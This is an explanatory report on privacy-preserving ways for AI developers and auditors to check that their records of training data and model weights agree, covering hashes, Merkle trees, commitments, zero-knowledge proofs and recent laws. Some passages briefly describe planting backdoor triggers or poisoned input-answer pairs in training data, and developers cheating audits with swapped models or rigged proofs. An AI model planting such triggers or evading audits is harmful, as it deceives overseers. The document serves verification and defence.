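# Privacy-preserving checks that a developer's and an auditor's records of training data and model weights match

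## The two inventories and the tools for comparing them

An AI developer trains a model on datasets and stores the result as weights, the numbers set during training. An outside auditor often has its own list of the datasets it believes went into the model, along with a copy or fingerprint of the weight file. The auditor may be a regulator, a firm hired by the developer, or a body acting for copyright owners. Privacy-preserving record matching techniques let the two sides find out whether their records agree without showing them to each other. Most of these techniques come from cryptography, and a few come from text search and the study of trained networks.

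These checks are needed because claims about training data currently rest on trust and reputation, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A developer that reports its own data could falsify the report. They propose a procedure for testing whether given weights resulted from training on a given dataset. The developer first gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They assume the auditor will keep all this safe and leave confidentiality to future work, but many developers will not agree to those terms.

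An auditor can get its record in several ways. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply developers with training data, so the auditor's list would exist before training began. It also gives an early example of comparing two weight records. A developer could train on the trust's data, secretly train further on data it scraped itself, and deploy the second model. To prevent this, the trust would send a fingerprint of the final weights to the cloud company hosting the model, which would check it against the file the developer uploads. In the scheme described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the auditor holds fingerprints of the training data and of periodic snapshots of the weights, but never the data or weights themselves.

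### What an inventory contains

An inventory is a party's record of the datasets and model files it says belong to a system, with an identifier for each item. Software companies have long kept a similar record for programs, called a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cyber agencies, published a minimum set of fields for an AI version. A model entry has a name, an identifier, a version, a producer, a licence, and a hash (the fingerprint just mentioned) with the algorithm that produced it. A dataset entry has a name, an identifier such as a web address, a hash of the dataset file, a licence, and a note of any other dataset from which it largely derives. It also covers provenance (where the data came from and how it was collected and processed) and sensitivity, which covers personal,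 copyrighted and freely accessible data. The fields are voluntary, though some jurisdictions may require parts of them by other routes.

Two honest parties could follow this guidance and still produce records that are hard to compare. The group describes the model hash as a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so one party may hash the weights alone while the other hashes a package that includes them, and the two hashes won't match even if the weights are identical. The dataset hash covers the whole file. If it differs between the two records, the auditor knows that the files differ, but not whether one document in a million changed or all of them did. Comparing the records document by document requires an inventory with an entry for each document.

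Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) present a more technical scheme in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. Their inventory includes a hash of the model file or of an exported version of it, references to the source datasets and their access conditions, and the model's numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. They also cite research in which existing tools for generating software inventories produced different results from the same input. A mismatch between two inventories may therefore come from the tools that generated them, even if both parties are honest.

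### Why neither side hands its record over

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons developers keep datasets closed. Open access could unlawfully reproduce copyrighted material or expose the people whose data is in the set. Datasets are also expensive to assemble, and their composition is intellectual property. A developer may also fear revealing that it knowingly trained on illegally collected data, which an auditor might want to find out.

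In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says the claimed secret is xAI's judgment about which datasets to use and how to use them. On that view, a bare list of dataset names reveals the secret even if no document leaks. A news report reposted as SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data* says xAI also claimed the size of its datasets as a secret. If that claim is right, even a matching protocol that reveals only the length of each party's list leaks something.

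Courts have so far been unreceptive to xAI's challenge to the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues (CNA, *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*). He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general (Mondaq, *When Courts Become The Regulator*). An appeals panel also appeared sceptical (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But the law requires only a high-level summary and leaves the weights and the full contents of the datasets private, so a developer that fully complies still has nearly all of its inventory to protect.

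The auditor also has secrets, and the most valuable is often a hidden test set, a collection of questions for measuring what a model can do. Reuel and colleagues explain that test questions posted openly on the internet end up in training data, either by accident or because someone wants better scores, and the scores then lose their meaning. Sending the developer the hidden questions to ask whether it trained on them would therefore spoil the test. The auditor may also hold personal data or licensed texts that it has no right to share.

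The developer and the auditor could give both records to a third party they trust. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that this rarely works in practice. The third party would need strong security, deep knowledge of how training works and access to the trade secrets, and often there is no one both sides trust.

### Five meanings of "match"

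The parties have to decide what question they want to answer before they choose a method. Here, D is the developer's list of documents, A is the auditor's list, and T is the set of documents the developer actually used in training.

The strictest comparison checks whether the lists are identical (D = A). A weaker one checks whether one list contains the other, in a direction that depends on the auditor's purpose. An auditor with a list of licensed works wants to know whether it includes everything the developer used (D ⊆ A), while an auditor that supplied safety data wants to know whether the developer used all of it (A ⊆ D). The parties may also want to know how many items the lists share, which is the size of the intersection D ∩ A. Or the auditor may want to know whether a single item x, such as a hidden test question or a withdrawn medical record, is absent from D.

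A protocol that counts shared items can answer all four questions if the parties know the lengths of both lists. If the count equals the length of A, then D contains A, and if it also equals the length of D, the lists are identical. An item is absent from a list if the count is zero when that list is compared with a list containing only that item. However, the count may reveal more than the question requires. For example, an auditor who only wanted to know whether the lists are identical also learns how much they differ.

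The fifth meaning is that a list is complete, D = T. Checking this means comparing D with what happened in training, and the auditor has no list of T to compare it with. Reuel and colleagues point out that showing a dataset has no harmful or copyrighted material does not show that the model was not trained on such material, because the developer may have used a different dataset. Two inventories can also agree on every entry while both lack the same item. The absence of x from D shows that the developer did not train on x only if D is complete.

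### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file gives a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so equal hashes are very strong evidence that the files are identical. Unequal hashes show that the files differ, but not by how much.

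A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. In a simple version, the developer joins a file m to a long random number r, hashes the two together, and publishes the result c = H(r, m). To open the commitment later, the developer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is binding because the developer cannot find another file that matches c, and hiding because c reveals nothing about m. Without the random number, anyone who guessed the file could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published value. For a long inventory, the developer can use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root commits the developer to the whole list.

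A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the form that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use, the prover runs an agreed computation on public and private inputs and produces a short proof that the output is correct. For example, the developer could search its list of documents for the hash of one document and prove the result. The list would be the private input, and the hash and a commitment to the list would be the public inputs. The auditor would learn whether the document is on the list and nothing else about the list. The proof applies only to the list the developer committed to, so it would be valid even if that list left out a thousand documents.

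Two other tools are common in this field. Private set intersection lets two parties learn which items their lists share, or how many, while revealing as little else as possible. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. The parties then trust the chip's maker for some of what they would otherwise have to prove.

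### How far the parties may cheat

Any guarantee that a protocol keeps data private or gives the right answer depends on an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. For example, a semi-honest developer would run the agreed software on its true list, then search the messages for hints about the auditor's test questions. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending malformed messages or quitting when it sees an unwelcome answer. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) call these two kinds of behaviour passive and active corruption in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. A covert party falls between the two and deviates only if it is unlikely to be caught. This is probably the best description of a company with a reputation to lose, but the assumption is useful only if the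 protocol detects cheating often enough to deter the company.

Protocols that defend against more kinds of cheating require more resources. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered secure multi-party computation, a general method by which several parties compute a result together while keeping their data hidden. They reason that an audit presupposes distrust, so it needs a version that withstands malicious participants. They roughly estimated that training a small, eight-layer image classifier this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in cloud fees. This suggests why few people propose running a whole audit with the method. Comparing two lists takes far less work than training a network, so the estimate is not a reason to avoid the method for that task.

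Lycklama and colleagues also require the protocol to identify any party that aborts an audit. Otherwise, a party could block every audit anonymously and without consequence.

A protocol that is secure against malicious parties can force a developer to process its list correctly, but it cannot by itself establish whether the list is the true one. Lycklama and colleagues observe that parties may change their data between training and audit, by accident or on purpose, so even a fully trusted auditor who sees everything at audit time is not enough. Their system, Arc, creates a cryptographic receipt at training time and checks the audit's inputs against it. This check covers only changes made after the receipt was created, and only for parties that took part in producing one.

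### A small worked case

A hypothetical example with six documents on each side is enough to show how the methods differ. The developer lists documents d1 to d6 and a weight file, W. The auditor lists d1 to d4; d5′, a copy of d5 with one word changed; d7, a document not on the developer's list; and W′, a copy of W saved at lower precision.

| Developer has | Auditor has | True relation |
|---|---|---|
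| d1, d2, d3, d4 | d1, d2, d3, d4 | Identical files |
| d5 | d5′ | Same text except for one word |
| d6 | – | On the developer's list only |
| – | d7 | On the auditor's list only |
| W | W′ | Same model, with the numbers rounded |

Both lists have six documents, so comparing their lengths reveals no mismatch. But neither list contains the other, since d6 is missing from the auditor's list and d7 from the developer's. The lists share four documents if only exact copies count, and five if near-duplicates also count. A near-duplicate is an item that is not identical to another but is similar above a stated threshold. The developer's list lacks d7 under either count, but whether it lacks d5′ depends on who is asking. Someone checking that a file is intact would treat it as a different file if one word had changed, while a copyright owner would surely say that the developer has the work.

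Weight files have the same problem, but more severely. Suppose W stores each number in 32 bits and W′ uses 16. A weight of 0.1234567 in W becomes roughly 0.1234741 in W′, and nearly every other number shifts by a similarly small amount. The two files will give similar answers to most prompts, yet their hashes will be unrelated. If both inventories record precision, as Radanliev and colleagues propose, the auditor at least has a harmless explanation to test, but a developer could offer the same explanation for a file that holds a different model.

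Comparing the two inventories cannot show whether either is complete. The developer may have trained W on d7 and left it off the list, the auditor may be wrong that d7 was used, or the developer may have also used a document d8 that is on neither list. Each inventory would have the same contents in all three cases.

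## What a match is meant to establish

Auditors compare records to answer a further question about a model, and that question determines which of the five meanings of "match" they need. What a match shows also depends on where the auditor's record came from. If the developer supplied it, a match shows only that the developer has been consistent. If the auditor fingerprinted the file during a test, or got a list of documents from their original supplier, a match shows that the developer's record agrees with evidence the developer didn't control.

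### The model tested is the model in use

An auditor who tests a model before release wants to know that the public will get the same one. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a case where an auditor correctly certifies that a model has some property, such as having no copyright-protected data in its weights, but a malicious provider then puts a different model into production and users have no way to tell.

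The check requires strict equality for a single item, the weights. The hash of the weights that the auditor tested must equal the hash of the weights now running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running the model in a trusted execution environment both when the auditor tests it and when it serves users. Each time, the processor hashes the model's code and weights and signs the result with the chip's private key. An inspector then compares the two signed hashes. The parties could compare hashes without this hardware, but a developer could more easily fake a match by sending the inspector the hash of the tested file while serving users from a different one.

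Honest developers can also fail a test of strict equality. Scher and Thiergart note that companies often modify a model between outside evaluation and release, so the hashes would differ. They suggest a cryptographically secured log of changes, which could show whether the released model was derived from the tested one with only a few changes. The parties could then agree on how much a model may change before it needs retesting.

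Reuel and colleagues point out that a product such as ChatGPT also has components besides its weights, including input and output filters, and that these components change over time. Two weight files can therefore match exactly even though the developer has removed a filter since the test. A public registry of versions might help, but Reuel and colleagues consider it unclear what the registry should store or how anyone would verify its entries.

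### The data declared is the data used

This goal requires the developer's list to be complete (D = T), and comparing two lists cannot show that it is. A clean dataset proves little if the developer trained on another one, so Reuel and colleagues want evidence available after training that links a particular dataset to particular weights.

The main candidate they discuss is Choi and colleagues' proof of training data. It can miss small additions of harmful data, such as the examples someone would use to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. It also does not apply where the developer cannot know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Another approach is membership inference, which uses a model's responses to guess whether a given text was in its training data. They also list showing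 that a model was *not* trained on a given dataset as an open problem.

The two directions of the equality may need different tests. The public data trust in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* must check that a developer used the trust's data (A ⊆ T) and that it used no other data (T ⊆ A). For the first check, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in its data. A model trained on that data should give the planted answers with high probability, while a model trained on other data should rarely do so. The paper cites work in which altering 0.01% of an image-caption dataset made a model give a chosen caption for a chosen image. It does not settle whether any method can plant pairs that developers cannot find and that do not harm the model. A developer that trained on both the trust's data and its own would also pass this test, so the second check needs other evidence. The paper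 suggests getting it by re-running parts of the training.

Lists can be incomplete without fraud. Aguirre and Millet expect developers to under-report because training involves many unplanned changes and competitors are close behind. Their prototype, AICert, is meant to produce the record without relying on the developer. A security chip on the server measures the running software, then binds the training data and procedure to the resulting weights. AICert covers only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and requires public data and Microsoft's Azure cloud. At publication, no third party had audited it.

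### Material that should be absent

A rule against using certain material can work from a list of what is allowed or a list of what is forbidden. With an allowed list, such as licensed works, the auditor runs the containment check (D ⊆ A). With a forbidden list, such as works whose owners have refused permission, the auditor checks that none of the developer's documents are on it (D ∩ A = ∅). An edited copy of a forbidden work will not match the original, so it passes the second check, but it fails the first because it is not on the allowed list. However, the first check also flags every harmless document missing from the allowed list.

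For personal data, the auditor may need to know only that a single record is absent. Copyright is harder because, as Reuel and colleagues observe, the law does not clearly define what counts as a violation in AI training. The parties may therefore disagree about what belongs on the forbidden list before they run any protocol.

Hazardous data is even harder to check for because rules about it usually describe a kind of content. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gives the example of checking whether a text dataset contains code for cybersecurity exploits. An auditor with a list of known exploits can find those, but not one that only the developer has. Finding unlisted exploits requires a program that examines the documents themselves.

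The amount of forbidden data may also be tiny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that an outsider could verify by overseeing large-scale use of AI chips. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data could be verified this way, but a rule about all of it might not be, since a developer could break it with little computing power. A ban on a particular document applies to all the data, so it might not be verifiable this way either.

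Hidden test questions also need to be absent from the training data, but a count of shared items may not be enough. Reuel and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta measured how much the training data for GPT-4 and Llama 2, respectively, overlapped with public tests, then compared scores on the affected and unaffected questions. An auditor would need to know which questions appeared in the training data to make the same comparison. The developer should not learn any of the questions, so the protocol has to give its result only to the auditor.

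Auditors and developers can look for leaked questions in simpler ways. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, includes a unique string of characters in its files so that developers can search for it, but the search misses questions copied without the string. Researchers also wrote a new version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, that matched the original in difficulty. Some models scored much lower on the new version, which suggests that they had seen the original questions or something close to them. That test requires no inventory from the developer, so private matching is most useful where an auditor cannot keep writing new questions.

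### Records after an incident

If a model causes serious harm, its developer may be tempted to remove an embarrassing dataset from the inventory. The auditor needs to know whether the current inventory equals the one that existed before the incident. This is also a test of strict equality, but it compares two versions of one party's inventory. The auditor never needs to have seen the inventory, because a commitment to it made before the incident is enough.

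The original list may still have been dishonest, but the developer would have had to leave out the dataset before knowing anyone would ask about it. A commitment made a week after the incident is therefore worth very little.

The same applies to weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, an AI safety law adopted in 2026, counts unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. A hash recorded earlier would show that the weights had changed, but investigators would need the old file to find out how, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. Reuel and colleagues also want older versions of commercial models to stay available, so that researchers can repeat their work, and say that companies often replace these models without notice.

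### Agreements between states

If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying, and any that cheated might have the resources of a state. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed framework for checking compliance, in a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They consider activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Organisations would declare which large computing clusters they own and how they use them, and the declarations would include weights, training data and code. Technology that protects confidentiality would process this material so that the verifier learns little beyond whether the organisation complied.

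The framework divides verification into checks on declared uses and checks for undeclared uses, each with two subgoals. The last column of the table below shows where record matching fits.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | What record matching can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared training and other uses happened as declared | Agreement with a record that the verifier obtained independently |
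| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require | Presence or absence of listed items; identity of tested and declared weights |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses | Little, unless the chips keep their own logs |
| 2.B | There are no undeclared large clusters | Nothing |

Separating 1.A from 1.B allows for a developer that is honest but breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that truthfully declares a dataset containing prohibited biological sequences. A match with the verifier's list of such sequences would reveal the violation, and would be possible because the declaration was honest.

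The exception for chip logs comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce the record of a training run that would have led to it. The auditor's record here comes from hardware, so a snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of training that the developer left out.

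Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. If a state can hide a data centre, better matching of declared records adds almost nothing. The remaining subgoals depend on other methods, such as tapping the network between chips and accounting for all the computing a data centre does.

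Narrower claims need fewer checks. An auditor who only wants to know whether a company released the model it submitted for testing does not need to search the country for hidden data centres. A claim that nobody has trained a model on certain data requires meeting all four subgoals. Many of the goals that matter most to the public involve showing that something has not happened, and record matching contributes least to these.

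### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation that regulators can request. From August 2026, it also lets the European Commission request information and evaluate models itself, with access to source code if necessary. The public summary describes data sources too broadly to support a document-by-document match. Aguirre and Millet complained in 2024 that the Act's documentation duties rely on trusting the provider's claims. The Commission's powers partly address that complaint, but an official who asks for the training data still has to establish that the provider handed over the right data.

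Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift in the United States from disclosure to independent verification. California's frontier AI law and New York's amended RAISE Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and begins in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

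The Illinois audit concerns compliance with the Act, which is mostly about catastrophic risk. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists the main duties, including publishing a safety framework and issuing a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. An auditor may therefore have to decide whether a release counts as substantially modified, and comparing weight records would help. The summary does not mention an inventory of training data.

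In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. This suggests that the bill regulates auditors' conduct and leaves other laws to require audits. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the March 2026 version, also mentions bans on conflicts of interest and on unauthorized disclosure of information.

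None of these laws appears to call for private matching, and Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the bill that passed the legislature gives auditors the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones, under security protocols. It protects secrets by restricting what the auditor may do with them. A developer could still offer a private match as part of its evidence, but the auditor would have little reason to accept it in place of the materials themselves.

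### Full access under confidentiality

Private matching may not be worth the trouble if an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and look at everything. Full access has several advantages. The auditor can follow up on anything odd, whereas a matching protocol checks only what the parties agreed on in advance. The auditor can also recognise a reworded document or a strange file name that a hash would miss. It can search the developer's data for its own test questions without revealing them, if it runs the search on a machine the developer cannot watch.

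Deeper access improves tests of the model as well. Reuel and colleagues cite an argument that evaluations can "produce misleading results" if the evaluator can only send questions to a model and read its answers. Scher and Thiergart say that good evaluations may require fine-tuning the model or examining its internals. They also see inspectors with access as a near-term option that can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

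The main argument against full access is that a leak cannot be undone. Even if a court fines an auditor for copying a weight file, a competitor who has seen the file will still know its contents. Baker and colleagues point out that weights and algorithms are the core intellectual property of AI companies and give an economic advantage to whoever holds them. Every auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. Legal limits on sharing personal or copyrighted data also still apply when an auditor promises secrecy.

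Legal secrecy also depends on courts that can enforce it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that a public trust could decrypt a developer's weights in-house, or use third parties legally bound to secrecy. Such a duty could plausibly restrain an accounting firm in Illinois, but it is much less likely to restrain a foreign government's inspectors, who could take what they learned home to a rival AI programme.

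Several arrangements fall between the two. OpenSAFELY, a British platform that Reuel and colleagues describe, lets researchers analyse patient records where they are stored, without seeing the raw data, and lets others see what the researchers do. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live at a data centre and have limited contact with their own government. The two sides could also run an agreed test on protected hardware that releases only a pass or a fail. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect, however, that a capable attacker could break the current hardware.

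Full access is probably better than private matching where a regulator can punish leaks and the developer may lawfully share the data, because the auditor learns more and needs no special cryptography. The case for private matching is stronger where the auditor is a competitor, a foreign state or a group of copyright owners, or where the auditor's own list must also stay secret. Even an auditor with full access to the data store sees only the files in it, and still has to find out whether the model was trained on them.

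## Fingerprints of datasets: hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Hashing a dataset as a single file shows whether two versions differ, but not where. To locate differences, the developer and the auditor each split the data into units, write every unit in the same form, hash the units and combine the hashes into one value, which they can sign and date. They must agree on these steps in advance, because a small difference in any of them produces unrelated hashes from the same text.

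### Choosing the unit

The parties could hash files, documents or sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Hashing files is easiest, but if two parties hold the same million articles and one stores them in ten files and the other in twenty, none of their hashes will match. Token sequences are closest to the model's training input, but developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so one extra document near the start shifts every later cut. Documents are usually the best unit for comparing two parties' lists, since copyright owners and people who write test questions ask about documents.

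Some schemes hash each training example together with facts about it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes the text with its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing, so a developer cannot later change a licence entry without changing the hash. But an auditor who got the same text from another source would compute a different hash, so two parties who want to compare lists should hash the text separately from the facts about it.

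The hash also has to cover the documents' text. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training ledger that commits to the dataset by hashing a list of document IDs. Unless each ID is derived from the document's content, a developer could replace the text behind an ID without changing the hash.

### Fixing a canonical form

Computers can store the same text as different bytes. An "é" may be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and Windows programs often end a line with two characters where Linux uses one. A canonical form is a set of rules that gives the same content the same bytes. For text, the rules might specify the character encoding, how to write accents and how to end lines.

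The parties could go further and ignore capital letters, punctuation and repeated spaces. More files with only trivial differences would then match, but so would some files with meaningful differences. In Python code, for example, the spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does. Rules like these don't help with reworded sentences, which need similarity fingerprints such as Datasig.

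The order of the records can also change a dataset's fingerprint. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training by repeating parts of it, hashes each record together with its position in the list. This suits its purpose, because training on the same documents in a different order produces different weights. Two parties who only want to know whether they hold the same documents should first sort their lists, for example by hash, and agree whether to count duplicates once or every time they appear.

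Even the hashing program's settings belong in the agreement. The signing tool that Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* can cut a large file into chunks, hash each chunk and then hash the list of results. This is faster than reading the file from start to finish, but it gives a different value from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, and changing the chunk size changes the value again. An inventory that gives only "SHA-256" as its algorithm would leave out something the other party needs. (Weights also need a canonical form, with extra difficulties over rounding and file formats.)

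### Building the tree

In the earlier example, each side has six documents. The developer hashes each of its documents to make a leaf of the tree. Leaf L1 is H(0, d1), where H is the hash function and commas mean that the strings are joined. It then hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, so P12 = H(1, L1, L2), and P34 and P56 are made the same way. At the next level, it hashes the first two pairs together to get Q = H(1, P12, P34). P56 has no partner at this level, so it moves up unchanged, and the root is R = H(1, Q, P56).

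The auditor does the same with d1 to d4, then d5′ and d7.

| Part of the tree | Developer | Auditor | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 1 to 4 | d1, d2, d3, d4 | d1, d2, d3, d4 | Yes |
| Leaves 5 and 6 | d5, d6 | d5′, d7 | No |
| P12, P34 and Q | From leaves 1 to 4 | From leaves 1 to 4 | Yes |
| P56 | From d5 and d6 | From d5′ and d7 | No |
| Root | From Q and P56 | From Q and P56 | No |

If the two sides exchange only their roots, they learn that the lists differ but not where. They could locate the difference by exchanging the two values under the root, then repeating this under whichever value differs until they reach the leaves. But every exchange reveals more of the tree, and the search depends on shared documents being in the same positions in both lists. If the auditor had put d7 first, each of its other documents would have moved one place and no leaf would have matched, even though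 the lists share four documents.

The prefixes 0 and 1 in the formulas keep leaves distinct from the values above them. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) takes this convention from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Without the prefixes, a 64-byte document made by joining L1 and L2 would have the same hash as the pair P12. A developer could then prove that this meaningless document was on its list, or pass off the root of a six-document list as the root of a shorter one.

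Xu and colleagues instead duplicate the last value at any level with an odd number of values, so the list a, b, c gets the same root as the list a, b, c, c. This is harmless if the parties only care which documents are present, but a developer could misstate how many entries it has. Hashing each entry's position into its leaf, as *OVIG* does, removes the ambiguity. Publishing the number of entries with the root also works, though a developer that treats the size of its dataset as a secret, as xAI does, would object.

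### Proving that a document is on the list

Suppose the auditor has the developer's root and wants to know whether d3 is on the list. The auditor hashes d3 to get L3, and the developer supplies L4, P12 and P56. The auditor then computes P34 from L3 and L4, Q from P12 and P34, and the root from Q and P56. If the result equals the root the developer published, d3 is on the list. To fake this proof, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

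A Merkle proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. *PrivaDE* (2025), which proposes a marketplace for training data, gives the length as log2(n) rounded up for a list of n items. Each hash is marked as going on the left or the right. For a billion documents, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, whereas sending the hash of every document would take 32 gigabytes. Doubling the dataset adds one hash to the proof.

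### Proving that a document is absent

The tree above gives no short proof that d7 is missing, because d7 could be anywhere in it. Sorting the leaves by hash solves this. Suppose hashes were two-digit numbers and the developer's six documents hashed to 12, 27, 41, 58, 73 and 90. If d7 hashes to 64, the developer shows the leaves for 58 and 73 and proves that they are fourth and fifth in the tree. In a sorted list, 64 would have to come between them, so d7 is absent. If d5′ hashes to 19, the developer can prove its absence in the same way, even though the list contains the same text with one word changed.

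A dishonest developer could exploit this method by leaving the list out of order, for example by putting 64 at the end, after 90. It could then show 58 and 73 side by side to an auditor who hoped d7 was absent, and give a valid proof for the last leaf to another who hoped it was present. Neither auditor could detect the trick from a handful of leaves.

A safer tree uses each entry's hash to decide where it goes, as in *AlDBaran* (2025), a system for recording the state of a blockchain. The hash determines the entry's branch and the route from there, which ends either at the entry or at a point that shows it is missing. Since each entry has only one possible route, the developer cannot give one auditor proof that a document is present and another proof that it is absent.

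### Guessing attacks and salts

A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess its contents. If an entry is a ten-digit telephone number, a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try all ten billion possibilities in about 17 minutes. Longer texts are no safer if they are public, because an auditor with its own copy of the web could hash every page and find out which ones are on the developer's list.

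Publishing only the root gives some protection, because someone testing a guess would have to reproduce the entire list. But if the developer used a well-known public dataset without changing it, anyone can compute the root for that dataset and compare it with the published one. Inclusion proofs weaken the protection further. The proof for d3 revealed L4, the plain hash of d4, so the auditor can test guesses about d4.

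The remedy is to commit to each document instead of merely hashing it. In the commitment introduced earlier, c = H(r, m), m is the document and r is a long random number called a salt. *ZKPROV* (2025) defines the two properties a commitment should have in general terms. For this formula they mean the following:

- Binding: the developer cannot find two pairs (r, m) and (r′, m′), with different documents m and m′, such that H(r, m) = H(r′, m′). Such pairs would be a collision in the hash function.
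- Hiding: someone who chooses two documents and receives a commitment to one of them cannot tell which it is any better than by tossing a coin. This requires the output to look random to anyone without r, which is a different assumption from collision resistance.

The salt should have a fixed length, or the developer could later claim that the last few bytes of the salt were the start of the document. Each document also needs its own salt, because opening a commitment reveals the salt, and the auditor could then test guesses about every other document with the same salt. With 32-byte salts, a billion documents require 32 gigabytes of random numbers, unless the developer generates the salts from one secret key.

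Other commitment formulas make later proofs easier. *ZKPROV* uses one called KZG, after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. The developer encodes its data as the coefficients f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on of a polynomial, then computes C = ∏ (g^(αⁱ))^(fᵢ), where g is a public element of a mathematical group and α is a secret number that must be deleted after setup. Anyone who kept a copy of α could open the commitment to false values. C is a single group element however long the data is, and the developer can combine several proofs about it into one. This basic formula contains no fresh random number, so anyone who guesses all the data can recompute C and confirm the guess.

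Salting can prevent the parties from matching their records. If the developer commits to document d1 as H(r, d1) and the auditor commits to it as H(s, d1), with independently chosen salts r and s, comparing the two values does not reveal that they committed to the same document. With a common salt, equal documents again give equal values, but each party can also test guesses about the other's list, so the salt keeps the lists secret only from outsiders.

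Salted commitments therefore help prevent a party from changing its record undetected, but comparing two secret records requires another protocol. The parties can use both, as in Arc, by checking that the developer enters the same list into that protocol as it committed to.

Meiklejohn and colleagues' design combines salted leaves with absence proofs. In an ordinary sorted tree, the neighbours shown in a proof and their order both leak information. The design replaces each plain leaf hash with a salted commitment and picks each entry's position with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, whose outputs look random to everyone else, and the holder can prove that a given output is correct. When the auditor names a document, the developer computes its position, proves that the position is correct, and proves whether the tree has an entry there.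 The auditor learns almost nothing about the other entries.

Meiklejohn and colleagues built a tree with 100 million entries in only 96 seconds, using code written for a similar registry at WhatsApp. Creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The researchers ran out of memory with larger trees but expect that disk storage would allow billions of entries. The main drawback is that an auditor has to show the developer the document it is asking about, so it can't use the method for hidden test questions.

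### Signing and dating the root

A root by itself does not show who created it or when. To identify itself as the author, the developer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance on AI inventories includes a field for this signature. It also distinguishes the inventory's author from the model's producer, so an auditor can sign its own inventory of someone else's model.

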